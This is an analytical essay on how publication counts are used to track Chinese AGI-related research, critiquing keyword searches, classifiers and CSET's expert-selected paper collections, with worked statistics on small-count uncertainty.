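The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research in September 2025 on what it calls "agentic cognitive intelligence". According to Qian, its system records how AI agents use tools in real situations and uses the records to train the model further. The institute calls this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) and says the system also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code.

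Qian thinks both are, by most technical readings, attempting recursive self-improvement, which many people at American laboratories consider the most likely route to AGI. But neither used that term or its Chinese equivalent. The Shanghai institute described its work in terms of agents' ability to act, and linked it to the government's "AI+" policy of spreading AI through the economy.

The 2022 list would have missed a Chinese abstract on the Shanghai research. The institute's phrase for "self-evolving" doesn't match the list's Chinese entry for "self-improving" (自我完善) or the one for recursive self-improvement, and the list's Chinese entry for "architecture search" uses the word for buildings. An English abstract on the same experiment might well contain "architecture search", so the list could have found it.

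Qian doesn't believe the laboratories are hiding anything. Automating programming and research is useful to a company whatever it thinks about AGI, and Chinese researchers often use "AGI" to mean something else, usually a system that learns by interacting with the physical world. They have no particular reason to use the terms Western analysts search for. If that is right, a search for AGI terms would tend to miss the kind of work that American laboratories consider most important.

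The MiniMax case is weaker evidence because it rests on a company's statement about how it writes code, which no search of research papers would have found. MiniMax also talks about AGI elsewhere. Qian quotes its chief executive, Yan Junjie, as saying that AGI is inherently multimodal. A company may use the term in an interview and leave it out of a technical announcement, so its vocabulary is a poor guide to its goals. Qian is also arguing for a thesis and chose examples that support it, so they show that such work exists but not how much of it there is.

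Keyword searches can also produce false positives. Qian describes Chinese academics who publish reports on how AGI could help manufacturing or the management of public data, partly to align their interests with the state's. Any search for the term would return these reports, though they may involve no work on AGI.

### Text classifiers

The main alternative to keyword search is a text classifier, a program that judges a paper by its whole title and abstract. Researchers train it on many papers that people have labeled as relevant or irrelevant. It learns which patterns of wording go with each label and can then estimate how likely a new paper is to be relevant. It doesn't need any particular phrase, so it can recognize a paper on machine learning that never uses the term "machine learning".

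Schoeberl and colleagues trained a classifier on arXiv's subject labels, counting six categories as AI, including robotics and computer vision. On about 234,000 arXiv papers held out of training, it had a precision of 89 percent and a recall of 87 percent, 25 points above the keywords' recall. It also found 81 percent of the conference papers, against 50 percent for the keywords. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it was trained on the same kind of labels that the test used and on many of the conference papers, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in recall on arXiv. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) also reports that its classifier outperformed search terms, scoring 0.15 higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

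Training requires thousands of labeled papers, and experts' time is expensive, so in *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) tested whether chatbots could do the labeling. Later that year, in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) skipped the training for two topics and instead instructed a large language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first summarized each paper's purpose, problem and methods in one sentence, then used the summary to classify the paper as being about developing large language models, designing or making chips, or neither. People labeled a small set of papers to help write the instructions and a larger random sample to test the results.

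| Method | Target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (Schoeberl and colleagues) | AI papers on arXiv | 79% | 62% |
| Keywords (Bianchini and colleagues) | AI papers among those that used supercomputers | 79% | 62% |
| Trained classifier (Schoeberl and colleagues) | AI papers on arXiv | 89% | 87% |
| Trained classifier (Aiken and colleagues) | Cybersecurity | 80% | 75% |
| Instructed language model (Aiken and colleagues) | Developing large language models | 88% | 100% |
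| Instructed language model (Aiken and colleagues) | Designing and making chips | 86% | 73% |

The rows measure different things, so their scores don't rank the methods. The perfect recall in the fifth row may also be unreliable, because papers on developing language models are a tiny fraction of all science and a random sample may have contained only a few of them. Still, the language model did well with far fewer labeled papers than a trained classifier needs, and current models are much stronger than one from 2024.

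The method affects China's share of the results as well as the total. When Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods to the merged corpus, 44 percent of the AI papers from the keyword search had an author at a Chinese institution, compared with 38 percent from the classifier. A method based on citations between papers gave 35 percent. Of the five million papers that at least one method selected, all four selected about 595,000.

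A classifier trained on arXiv's labels can't identify AGI papers, because arXiv has no category for AGI. An analyst could instead give a language model a definition of AGI research and have it select the papers that fit. The analyst would still have to choose the definition, and the choice would affect the results. Zhu's definition would select papers on simulated children, while one based on recursive self-improvement would select papers like the Shanghai institute's. But readers could examine and dispute a written definition more easily than they could work out what 156 keywords amount to. The analyst could also apply several definitions to the same papers and see which institutions rank highly under all of them.

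Language is a bigger obstacle, since CSET's existing classifiers need an English title or abstract and can't classify papers that have neither. Public statistics built on these classifiers have the same gap, such as Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which charts CSET's counts.

For studies that need both languages, Schoeberl and colleagues recommend using the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese. They say they did not test the Chinese keywords, and advise checking the results carefully by hand. This combination makes sense for finding as many papers as possible, but in a ranking it could reproduce the problem of the two universities. If the Chinese keywords perform like the English ones, the search will find about 87 percent of the relevant papers from an institute that publishes in English and about 62 percent from one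 that publishes in Chinese. Current language models read Chinese well enough to apply the same instructions to papers in both languages, provided that someone who reads Chinese checks a sample of the results.

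## Selecting papers by expert judgment

For its 2023 study of cognitive AI, CSET used software to find candidate papers but had people decide which ones to keep. The 850 papers they chose are the "AGI-related" publications it credits to Peking University and other institutions. CSET lists eight steps:

1. Write search terms in Chinese and English.
2. Run them on the web and in journal databases.
3. Have experts narrow down the results.
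4. Use details of the chosen papers, such as authors and funding codes, to search again.
5. Combine the results and work out which names belong to the same person or institution.
6. Have experts assess what the papers say and how good they are.
7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge where the field is heading.

A human reader can discard a paper that mentions AGI only to please a funder, and can keep one on robot memory that never uses the term. CSET thought human judgment was necessary because nobody can draw a clear line between innovative and routine AI research. It calls the topic "intrinsically ill-suited to measurement", although people cite its study for the numbers.

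### Twelve topics

CSET started from what it calls bottlenecks, things that people do easily but AI did badly. It sorted them into twelve categories and wrote search terms for each category.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Affective computing | Artificial emotion, and recognizing people's feelings from faces, posture or text |
| Applications | Systems that include a person, such as brain-computer interfaces |
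| Awareness | Self-consciousness, empathy, moral reasoning, understanding other minds |
| Brain-inspired AI | Models of thinking based on the brain, if they go beyond perception |
| Embodiment | Robots and navigation, as ways for AI to learn from its surroundings |
| Generative AI | Large language models and image generators |
| Hardware | Chips and components that imitate neurons |
| Memory | Recalling events and associations as people do |
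| Pattern recognition learning | Learning from few examples, by imitation or continuously |
| Perception | Vision, attention, awareness of a situation |
| Reinforcement learning and imagination | Planning, creativity, games, learning from rewards |
| Sensemaking | Reasoning, intuition, cause and effect, common sense, language |

These categories are so broad that a large part of AI research would fit at least one of them. They also overlap, since a paper on robot navigation could go under embodiment, perception or reinforcement learning. The topic requirement can't have excluded many papers, so most of the selection must have depended on whether the readers thought a paper was advanced enough.

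Many of the papers were about machine learning and had nothing to do with biology. CSET kept them if they aimed at a human mental ability, and treated them as brain-inspired in effect. In an endnote, CSET defends this with Deng Xiaoping's saying that a cat's color doesn't matter if it can catch mice. CSET also included large language models, but says they were not a specific focus.

### From 500 papers to 850

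The first search returned about 500 documents from 2018 to 2022, the years after the government's 2017 AI plan. The analysts removed pure neuroscience and studies that only used AI to process brain data. They also set aside many papers on brain-computer interfaces for a separate study. About 376 documents must have remained, because the next search added about 130 and brought the total to 506.

This second search looked for other papers by the same authors. CSET didn't have the resources to look up everyone, so it scored the papers and looked up the authors of those with at least three points. A paper got two points if the study's expert considered it significant, and one point for passing each of four other tests:

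- **Journal:** it ranked in the top half, on the average of two rankings from CNKI.
- **Funder:** the money came from either of China's two main national research funds, for natural and social science, or from a national ministry.
- **Citations:** the number was in the top half, adjusted for the year of publication.
- **Downloads:** the number from CNKI was in the top half, with the same adjustment.

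Suppose a team publishes a paper in 2021 on teaching a robot arm by imitation, and the expert isn't impressed.

| Test | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Not significant | 0 |
| Journal | Top half | 1 |
| Funder | National Natural Science Foundation | 1 |
| Citations | Bottom half | 0 |
| Downloads | Top half | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

The paper passes without the expert's approval. A paper the expert admired would get two points and fail if it met none of the other tests.

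This could have happened often. If half of all papers passed each of the four other tests, and the results were independent, five of the 16 equally likely combinations of results would include at least three passes. So 31 percent of the papers the expert didn't approve would get through anyway. The real proportion could be higher, because papers in good journals tend to get more citations and downloads. About a third of the real papers passed, but CSET doesn't say how many of those had the expert's approval.

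Papers that failed the score were still counted, but the analysts didn't search for other work by their authors. Suppose two scientists have each written five relevant papers, and the first search finds one by each. If only the first scientist's paper passes, the analysts look up that scientist and find the other four. The count is then five papers for the first scientist and one for the second. Papers scored higher for prestigious journals, national funding and citations, so the extra search probably favored established scientists and their institutions.

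To get from 506 papers to 850, CSET searched for work by leading AI scientists it knew from earlier research, and for studies featured on the websites of Chinese AI institutes. It also followed CNKI's subject codes and lists of related papers, and government grant codes. It checked a complete run of one Chinese AI journal for omissions and added English-language papers. CSET then pruned the list in several rounds.

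At most 376 of the final 850 papers, or 44 percent, came from the first search. The analysts found most of the rest by following up particular people, institutes and links between papers. Searching this way is reasonable, since CSET says that keywords usually miss relevant work and that a second search can double the number of papers. But the analysts were bound to find more papers where they looked hardest.

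### Topics and authors

The analysts assigned 105 of the 850 papers to more than one topic, for a total of 995 assignments. There was a spike in pattern recognition learning, partly because CSET included samples of the more advanced papers on recognizing faces, emotions and gaits, though it left out most such work. The size of the category therefore depends on how many samples the analysts took. Another 61 papers, or 7 percent, were about AGI in general.

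CSET puts most weight on having found papers on every topic. It concludes that Chinese scientists are researching all the areas that should in principle support general AI. This is true, but CSET was almost certain to find papers on topics such as perception and planning, because China produces an enormous amount of AI research and CSET searched for each topic separately. The quality of the papers would be more informative. CSET says it found real exploratory depth when it read them, but it didn't publish ratings that would let anyone check.

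The papers had more than 2,000 authors between them. To save work, the analysts recorded only three or four per paper: the first author, anyone who shared the work equally, the corresponding author and the last author, who is often the senior scientist. This gave them about 1,760 Chinese names. Only 245 of these, about 14 percent, appeared on more than one paper.

CSET takes the large number of authors as a sign that interest in general AI is widespread. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if most of these people had touched on a relevant subject only once in five years. CSET did not look up their other work, so it may also have missed relevant papers by some of them. The number of people is uncertain too, because CSET could not find the Chinese characters for the names of 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications. A scientist who published in both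 languages might therefore be counted twice.

Ten scientists had seven or more papers, and half of them worked at the automation institute CASIA. One of the others, Gao Wen of Peking University, has published more than 1,000 papers, mostly on computer vision and video coding, so about seven on suitable topics are weak evidence that Gao is trying to build AGI. Perhaps the most surprising name is Liu Jianwei, who works on machine learning at the China University of Petroleum.

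CSET says these ten had already come up in its earlier research on the internet, and it treats their appearance in scientific journals as further evidence for China's claims. But CSET had searched for papers by leading scientists from its earlier research, so many of the same names were likely to appear.

Some authors also gave affiliations abroad. The United States appeared on 66 papers, the United Kingdom on 18, and Australia and Singapore on 11 each. The counts for the ten foreign locations in these figures total 122, so at most 14 percent of the papers had an affiliation in one of them. Authors claimed an affiliation with the University of California, Los Angeles, 28 times, far more than with any other foreign institution, because BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, used to run a research center there.

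CSET concludes that foreign contributions help the research but don't drive it. The count probably understates those contributions. It would have missed a foreign co-author in the middle of a long list of names, and it leaves out 13 papers with authors at the Chinese branches of multinationals such as Microsoft. An affiliation also doesn't show where a scientist trained. CSET says elsewhere in the study that most Chinese scientists active in the field have worked abroad or will.

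### Checking against the earlier list

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues relied mainly on organizations' public statements to identify 20 that seemed to be pursuing general AI. CSET found relevant papers from 17 of them in the 2023 collection. They averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all 370 Chinese institutions in the collection, and CSET says this affirms the earlier choices.

Two of the three missing organizations were brain-research centers, whose absence CSET attributes to its decision to exclude papers where AI played only a supporting role. The third was Horizon Robotics, a smaller company that makes chips for vehicles.

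The difference between the averages is even larger than it looks, because the 3.9 includes the 17 organizations. The other 353 institutions average about 2.9. CASIA alone had 152 of the 17 organizations' roughly 428 papers, but the other 16 still had a high average of about 17.

Some of this agreement was built into the method. Hannas and colleagues used published research as well as public statements to compile the 2022 list. CSET then used scientists from its earlier work and the websites of AI institutes to find papers for the 2023 collection. When analysts search for papers by people at known organizations, they tend to find more papers from those organizations than from ones they didn't search for.

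Size also affects these results. An organization counted as present if it had at least one paper in five years, which is easy for a company as large as Huawei or Tencent. Large research organizations publish more on most subjects, so they would probably exceed the average for 370 institutions even if they had no interest in AGI. Two of the three institutions with the most papers, Peking University and Tsinghua University, were not among the 20.

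CSET could have made the check fairer by counting only the 376 or so papers from the first search, before it began following up known people. It could also have compared each organization with one of similar size that wasn't on the list. If the listed organizations still had many more papers, that would be good evidence that public statements and research go together. As it stands, the check mainly shows that most of the organizations publish on the topics CSET chose, which is useful to know but is only weak evidence about the quality of the original list.

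### Judgments outsiders cannot repeat

CSET is fairly frank about the study's weaknesses. It didn't have time to go through all the papers' bibliographies, which would have turned up more titles. It also left out one possible route to AGI, in which brain-computer interfaces let people share their thinking. Most importantly, it says the decisions about which papers to include "rested on expert opinion that cannot be reproduced externally".

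*China's Cognitive AI Research* says that the spreadsheet and the 850 papers are available for inspection, but CSET's one-page *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* offers the data to "appropriate partners". Someone who inspects the chosen papers can look for ones that don't belong, but would also need the discarded papers to tell whether the analysts wrongly rejected any.

The 2023 study gives no way to tell how much the result would change with a different expert. The 2024 study of brain-computer interfaces offers some help, because Hannas and colleagues had two experts judge the papers independently. The experts decided whether each paper showed a current or potential use of the technology to enhance the mind, as opposed to restoring a lost ability.

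A keyword search found 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022, but only 106 were approved by both of the two experts who reviewed them. The team added 35 papers from other sources, then searched for more work by these papers' authors and by scientists it already knew, which produced 473 more candidates. Both experts rejected 103 of them. The team kept the other 370, including 109 that only one expert had approved.

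The two experts disagreed about at least 109 of the 473 papers (23 percent), so they agreed on at most 77 percent. Two people who approved papers at random, at about the same rates as these experts, would agree on a little over half. The experts did much better than chance, but a collection chosen by one could have been noticeably different from a collection chosen by the other.

The subject of the 2023 study was, if anything, harder to define. Even slight disagreement could change its ranking, since Peking University finished only one paper ahead of CASIA.

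The same figures also show how useful it is to follow authors. Hannas and colleagues report that the experts rejected 93.2 percent of the papers from the keyword search but only 21.8 percent of those from the second search. The comparison is unfair because a paper needed approval from both experts in the first round but from only one in the second. Under the stricter rule, at least 45 percent of the second group would have failed. That is still a big improvement on 93.2 percent, so their point holds, though the gap is smaller than they suggest.

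Further rounds brought the collection to 709 papers. The experts then reviewed them all again, using what they had learned, and removed 46. The final 663 therefore included at most 106 papers from the original keyword search, or 16 percent. Like the 2023 collection, the final set depended heavily on whose work the team decided to follow.

Hannas and colleagues tested this collection in two ways. First, eight of ten organizations from their 2022 list reappeared among the leading institutions, but this result has the same problem as the 17 of 20, because the team had used known organizations and scientists as starting points. The second test was better because someone else had chosen the names. In 2023 two laboratories in Tianjin gave awards to Chinese scientists for research on brain-computer interfaces. Leaving aside two lifetime awards, 13 of the 15 winners were among the authors the team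 had counted. But the awards were for brain-computer interface research in general, so they confirm that the team found prominent scientists in the field, not that those scientists want to enhance healthy minds.

### A more mechanical method

The 2020 study relied less on individual readers' judgment. Hannas and colleagues searched CNKI for Chinese-language articles from 2010 to 2019 on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces, and found about 22,000 documents. They narrowed these down, partly by hand, to 561 papers on brain-inspired AI.

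They then extracted 2,191 keywords from the 561 papers and assigned each one by hand to one of ten topics, such as planning, episodic memory or attention. If a keyword was too general to fit a topic, they discarded it along with the paper it came from. This left 352 papers. People had sorted the keywords and helped choose the papers, so CSET's later description of the sample as "machine-generated" is only partly right.

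This method's rules are easier to see. Hannas and colleagues printed their search terms in an appendix, and listed words that ruled out a journal if they appeared in its name, including "education", "food" and "global". With the sorted keywords as well, another team could nearly repeat the exercise. But keywords are a poor guide to what a paper achieves. The team also left out papers in English and did not look for other work by the same authors.

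CSET's researchers found papers on all ten topics. They argued that because 352 of the 561 papers survived selection, China was, roughly speaking, addressing the hard problems of brain-inspired AI. A safer conclusion is that those papers used keywords associated with the hard problems. CSET notes that its 2023 results are consistent with the earlier ones, but the same core team ran both studies and chose similar topics, so the agreement adds little evidence.

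| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Brain-inspired AI | Cognitive AI | Brain-computer interfaces that could enhance healthy minds |
| Years covered | 2010–2019 | 2018–2022 | 2020–2023 |
| Languages | Chinese | Chinese and English | Chinese and English |
| Method of selection | Keywords that people had sorted by topic | Readers' judgment, with expert advice | Two experts judging separately |
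| Search for authors' other papers | No | Yes, for some authors | Yes, in several rounds |
| Final number of papers | 352 | 850 | 663 |
| Main conclusion | The research program is real, but AGI is unlikely soon | China's claims to be working toward AGI are genuine | Devices worn outside the skull match those of other advanced countries, and implants are catching up |

The 2024 study's conclusion compares China with other countries. The 663 papers were all Chinese, so the two experts also drew on what they already knew about research elsewhere.

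### No share and no comparison

The 2023 collection can't show what share of Chinese AI research is related to AGI. CSET says most of the papers it came across were about routine applications, and it excluded thousands of these, on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones, teaching and "safe cities". It also passed over many papers on surveillance and military uses because the technology was old. It doesn't give exact numbers for these exclusions. Even if it did, dividing 850 by the total would be misleading, because the analysts made special efforts to find more AGI-related papers but not to find more of the rest.

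CSET also did not search for any other country's papers, so there is nothing to compare the 850 with. Someone who followed the same eight steps for Canada or the United Kingdom, starting with well-known scientists there, would surely find hundreds of papers on memory, perception, reasoning and robots. Without such a test, it is hard to know how far a collection like this reflects a national push for AGI rather than what any country with a lot of AI research would produce.

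CSET only wanted to know whether there was real research behind Chinese scientists' statements about AGI, and a few hundred good examples are enough to answer that. It says the collection is not meant to represent Chinese AI research in general or to compare China's efforts with those of other countries. But CSET goes further than the evidence in its one-page summary, where it says the papers confirm earlier judgments that the pursuit of broadly capable AI is Chinese "state policy". Papers can show what scientists are working on, but finding out the state's policy requires reading its plans.

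Most of the study's caveats were missing from the press coverage. A Newsweek article listed on CSET's news page (2023) had the headline "China Aims To Replicate Human Brain in Bid To Dominate Global AI". The headline is at least about China's aims, but much of the research was ordinary machine learning that did not try to copy the brain.

Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* is a clearer case of misuse. It reports that Chinese researchers published about 850 studies on AGI from 2018 to 2022, and that this puts China ahead of the West, particularly the United States. But CSET counted papers only for China. A comparison would require searching for American papers just as thoroughly and having the same experts judge them by the same standard.

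The article gets other numbers wrong too. It says about 500 of the studies covered subjects such as practical applications of AI, but CSET's first search found about 500 papers in total, and the analysts then removed those on routine applications. It also places 500 of the institutions in Beijing, although the whole collection had only 370 Chinese institutions. Ynetnews repeats CSET's warning about another "missile gap", but its own headline could contribute to one.

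## Following the count over time

Analysts count papers by year or quarter because a single total can't show whether a program is new, growing or over. If a university that had never written about AGI publishes ten papers on it in one year, someone there may have won a grant and hired staff. A steady rise over several years suggests that the program is growing, and a sudden fall suggests that it has closed, unless the work has become secret. The 2022 list of warning signs by Hannas and colleagues includes disappearances and "spikes in articles defining 'intelligence'".

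CSET has published one such series for a provincial university and another for a whole field of Chinese research. The university is a good test case because other documents record what happened there.

### The artificial brain at Xiamen

In 2008 the Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis began a project at Xiamen University to build what the team called China's first artificial brain. *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, covers the first six months. The project had a four-year budget of 10.5 million yuan and about 20 people, eight of them professors.

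The team planned to build the brain out of tens of thousands of small neural networks, each with one simple job, such as recognizing a face. Software would change the networks' connections at random, keep the versions that did the job best, and repeat. People would then link the finished networks together to control a waist-high robot that walked on two legs. By October 2008 the team had detectors for faces, shoes and mobile phones, and the shoe detector rejected faces about 95 percent of the time. One group had the task of giving the robot some self-awareness but hadn't yet worked out what that would involve. The team hoped that by the end of 2011 a casual observer would feel that the robot "has a brain behind it".

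Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who helped lead the project's language group, spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, partly to look into de Garis's stories about the country's potential for AGI. He wrote in *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009) that the answer to almost any difficult question in China was some form of "maybe" or "sort of".

De Garis retired around 2010. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, thought the project had ended with the retirement, while Hannas and colleagues date the end to 2011, when the contract was due to run out. Baum probably considered the laboratory and left it out of the survey because it seemed to have closed. Hannas and colleagues write that Baum "de-listed" it, but Baum describes the survey as the first of active AGI projects, so there was probably no earlier list to remove it from.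 The follow-up survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), where Baum works, does not include the university either.

In 2021 Hannas and colleagues searched for papers using one set of terms for de Garis's project and another for AGI. They plotted the results by year from 2008 to mid-2021, separating papers that matched the project's terms from the remaining AGI papers. They concluded that the end of the project had only a temporary effect on open AGI research at the university.

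They also used other evidence to conclude that the university was moving back toward AGI research, "if it ever left it", even without a "hot" program. Ji Rongrong, a professor at the university's AI institute, had said that the key to AGI was to solve "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The institute and Tencent had jointly announced that AGI would come from combining different kinds of data, such as text and images. At least five members of de Garis's team still had posts at the university, and one of them, Jiang Min, was working on AGI and writing papers with Goertzel.

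That conclusion may well be right, but the statements and the people support it better than the series does.

### Small numbers

The vertical scale of the Xiamen chart stops at 16 papers a year. With counts this low, the line will go up and down even if nothing at the university changes. Suppose a group produces papers independently of one another at a steady average rate. The number that appear in any one year will still vary, typically by about the square root of the count:

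uncertainty of a count n ≈ √n

A count of 16 is uncertain by about 4, and a count of 4 by about 2. The true average will lie within that distance of the count roughly two-thirds of the time. When comparing two years with counts a and b, the difference is uncertain by about √(a + b).

A fall in the count from 16 one year to 9 the next could be chance, even though it looks as if the program has lost almost half its strength. The difference is 7, with an uncertainty of √(16 + 9), or 5. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still turn up nearly one time in five. A series from 2008 to 2021 contains 13 year-to-year changes, so two or three could be that large by chance.

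Real publication counts vary by more than their square root because papers are not independent. A team may send four papers to the same conference, or a journal may publish a special issue. The square root is therefore best treated as a minimum, and it also leaves out errors from missing databases and badly chosen keywords.

The two sets of terms also cover different groups of people. The project's terms mostly follow one team, so those papers were almost certain to decline once the team broke up. The AGI terms can match a paper by anyone at the university, including people who have nothing to do with building AI. Zhu Jing, the dean of humanities, contributed slides on the definition of AGI to a conference in 2020. If philosophers begin to write papers on such questions, the count can recover even if nobody has resumed work on the artificial brain.

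Hannas and colleagues had a good reason to use both sets. The abstract of the report by de Garis and colleagues describes an artificial brain, neural networks and a robot, but doesn't mention AGI, so a search for AGI alone would have missed the project's own report. But using both sets means a 2009 paper and a 2020 paper may be on the same chart for quite different reasons. Two separate charts would have made it clearer whether the old work continued or new people had begun to use the term.

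Goertzel, who was a visiting professor at Xiamen, may also account for much of the series. Hannas and colleagues credit him with some 34 publications between 1991 and 2021 written with people affiliated with the university. One of them, *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011), lists him under two American organizations as well as Xiamen. Hannas and colleagues don't say how many of the 34 are on the chart. No year has more than 16 papers, so it would be useful to see the line without his.

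### Papers written with companies

Hannas and colleagues say that five organizations "all have or will have AGI research programs", and also counted the papers that Xiamen researchers wrote with each. They found 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the automation institute CASIA and 11 with Alibaba. The total is 190, or fewer if some papers had authors from more than one of the five.

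The counts include papers on any subject. Tencent runs games and messaging services, and Huawei makes phones and network equipment. Both have many uses for machine vision and pattern recognition, which are among the Xiamen institute's main subjects. Hannas and colleagues say the papers "show the existence of collaboration networks only", but they introduce the counts as one of the "other indicators of an AGI program".

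Their charts suggest that most of this joint work had little to do with AGI as they define it. The university never had more than 16 AGI-themed papers in a year. The scale for joint papers runs to 80 a year, with marks at every 20, so at least one year probably had more than 60. If so, at least 73% of the joint papers in the busiest year didn't match the AGI or artificial-brain terms.

Counting only the joint papers that matched those terms would have been more informative. Even ten such papers would be fairly good evidence of a shared interest in AGI. The 93 papers show that Xiamen's researchers work with Tencent a lot, which is useful if other evidence shows that Tencent has an AGI program.

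### Correcting a series

Besides allowing for small numbers, an analyst should compare the number of AGI papers with the number of all AI papers from the same institution. Chinese universities have been publishing more AI research of every kind, so a rise in AGI papers may just be part of that growth. AI tools that make papers quicker to write have probably added to it in recent years.

The CNKI ranking in the 2022 study also has figures for 2015, which show how much an institution's total AI output can change. Peking University's School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science had 386 AI papers in 2015 and 795 in 2020. If its AGI papers had also doubled, AGI would have been no larger a share of its AI work than before. The 20 organizations with the most AI papers in 2020 together published 47 percent more that year than in 2015. This somewhat exaggerates the general growth, because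 the list favors organizations that had recently grown. The changes also varied widely, with Renmin University's output rising to 3.5 times its 2015 level and that of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics falling by 6 percent. A national average would therefore be a poor substitute for each institution's own total. Xiamen University isn't among the 20, so the study gives no total to compare its AGI papers with.

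A good report would give both the number of AGI papers a university publishes and their share of its AI papers. If the university doubles all its AI research, it is doing twice as much work on AGI, which matters to anyone worried about its capacity. The share stays the same in that case, and it rises only if AGI becomes a higher priority within the university's AI research.

Publication counts lag behind a program because research takes time to reach print. De Garis's team wrote its report in October 2008, about six months after the project began, and published it in 2009. The book chapter with Goertzel came out in 2011, after de Garis had retired. A yearly count would have shown the project's start late, and would have kept rising or held steady after its leader had left. Anyone who had read the university's announcements would have known sooner.

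Databases then take time to add what journals have published, so almost any series seems to fall at the end. An analyst can estimate the gap by repeating the same search every few months. If the count for an early quarter was 60 when first checked and eventually settled at 80, the first search found 75 percent of the papers, and a similar correction may suit the latest quarter. Leaving out the last year or two is simpler, but that delay is too long for a warning system.

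In a hypothetical example, an analyst applies all three corrections to a university's publication counts at the start of 2026. The database has all of the university's papers from 2021 and 2023, but only an estimated 75 percent of those from 2025.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-related papers found | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| All AI papers found | 400 | 600 | 525 |
| Part of the year's papers in the database | 100% | 100% | 75% |
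| AGI-related papers, corrected for delay | 10 ± 3 | 18 ± 4 | 20 ± 5 |
| AGI-related papers as a share of AI papers | 2.5% ± 0.8 | 3.0% ± 0.7 | 2.9% ± 0.7 |

The data are consistent with either a small new program or no change. The counts in the first row rise after 2021 and fall by 2025, but the decline disappears after correcting for delay, since 15 papers divided by 0.75 is 20. Most of the growth also disappears when measured as a share, which rose by half a percentage point between 2021 and 2023, with an uncertainty of about one point in that difference.

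The share for 2025 needed no correction for delay, because the AGI count and the total were each missing a quarter of their papers. Leaving the share uncorrected is valid only if AGI papers and other papers enter the database equally fast. If AGI papers tend to appear on arXiv and the rest in slower Chinese journals, the latest share will be too high.

The example also shows that only large changes can be detected in a series this small. A common standard for taking a change seriously is that it be about twice its uncertainty. For the rise in the share between 2021 and 2023 to meet that standard, the university would have needed about 30 AGI-related papers in 2023, three times as many as in 2021. An analyst could miss a program that only doubled its output. Grouping the years reduces the relative uncertainty, since three years of 15 papers each total 45, with an uncertainty of about 7, but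 then the analyst can't tell when within those years the change happened.

### Embodied AI by the quarter

In the December 2025 study of embodied AI, Hannas and colleagues plotted papers by quarter from January 2022 to September 2025. They searched only titles and abstracts, in the merged corpus and separately in CNKI, for five terms: "embodied intelligence", "embodied artificial intelligence", "embodied AI", 具身智能 and 具身人工智能. They kept papers with at least one affiliation in China and removed duplicates. The data for the last quarter are incomplete, according to an endnote that also lists the search terms. The study doesn't give the total number of papers.

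Hannas and colleagues describe a temporary rise in the first quarter of 2023, a continuous rise from the next quarter, and a spike in the second quarter of 2025. The overall growth is hard to doubt. Delay should have reduced the most recent counts more than the earlier ones, so papers with these terms probably increased more steeply than the chart shows.

Their account of the details is less convincing. They say the rise in early 2023 "coincides with the appearance of embodied AI centers in Beijing and Shanghai". But their timeline has the Beijing center opening on 2 November 2023, seven months after the first quarter ended. They don't give a month for the Shanghai center, but even a center that opened in January could hardly have published much by March. The earliest event on the timeline, a Beijing city policy that mentions embodied intelligence, dates from 30 May 2023, which is also too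 late to explain the rise.

The early rise may have been chance, since the field was still small. It may also have come from how databases date papers. When they know only the year, they often date a paper 1 January, which adds papers to the first quarter. If so, the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 should also stand out, but Hannas and colleagues describe the growth in that period as continuous.

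The spike in 2025 may be partly due to delays in the data. The second quarter was the last one with reasonably full data. If the number of papers keeps rising and the final quarter is incomplete, the quarter before it will look like a peak. Repeating the search now, more than a year later, would show whether the number of papers really fell in the third quarter.

The study also ranks the institutions. These are the top 12, with the uncertainty from the square-root rule added.

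| Institution | Papers | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 43 | ± 7 |
| Peking University | 26 | ± 5 |
| Zhejiang University | 17 | ± 4 |
| Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 16 | ± 4 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 15 | ± 4 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 15 | ± 4 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 15 | ± 4 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | 13 | ± 4 |
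| Tongji University | 13 | ± 4 |
| China Unicom | 11 | ± 3 |
| Sun Yat-sen University | 8 | ± 3 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 7 | ± 3 |

Tsinghua's lead over Peking University is about twice its uncertainty, so it is probably more than luck. Below them, the order from Zhejiang to China Unicom could easily change if the count covered another period. The original table may also contain a mistake, since it places the Chinese Academy of Sciences third, above Zhejiang, which has a higher figure.

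The 12 counts add up to 199 over 15 quarters, or about 13 a quarter for all the institutions combined. Tsinghua averaged about three. A quarterly line for any one institution would show almost nothing but chance variation, so the method can track the national field but can't detect the start of a program at a particular university.

China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator, is the only company among the top 25. Hannas and colleagues call this an anomaly and quote a Unicom manager who said the company was upgrading its mobile networks to support embodied AI. That sounds more like an interest in network traffic from robots than a plan to build AGI.

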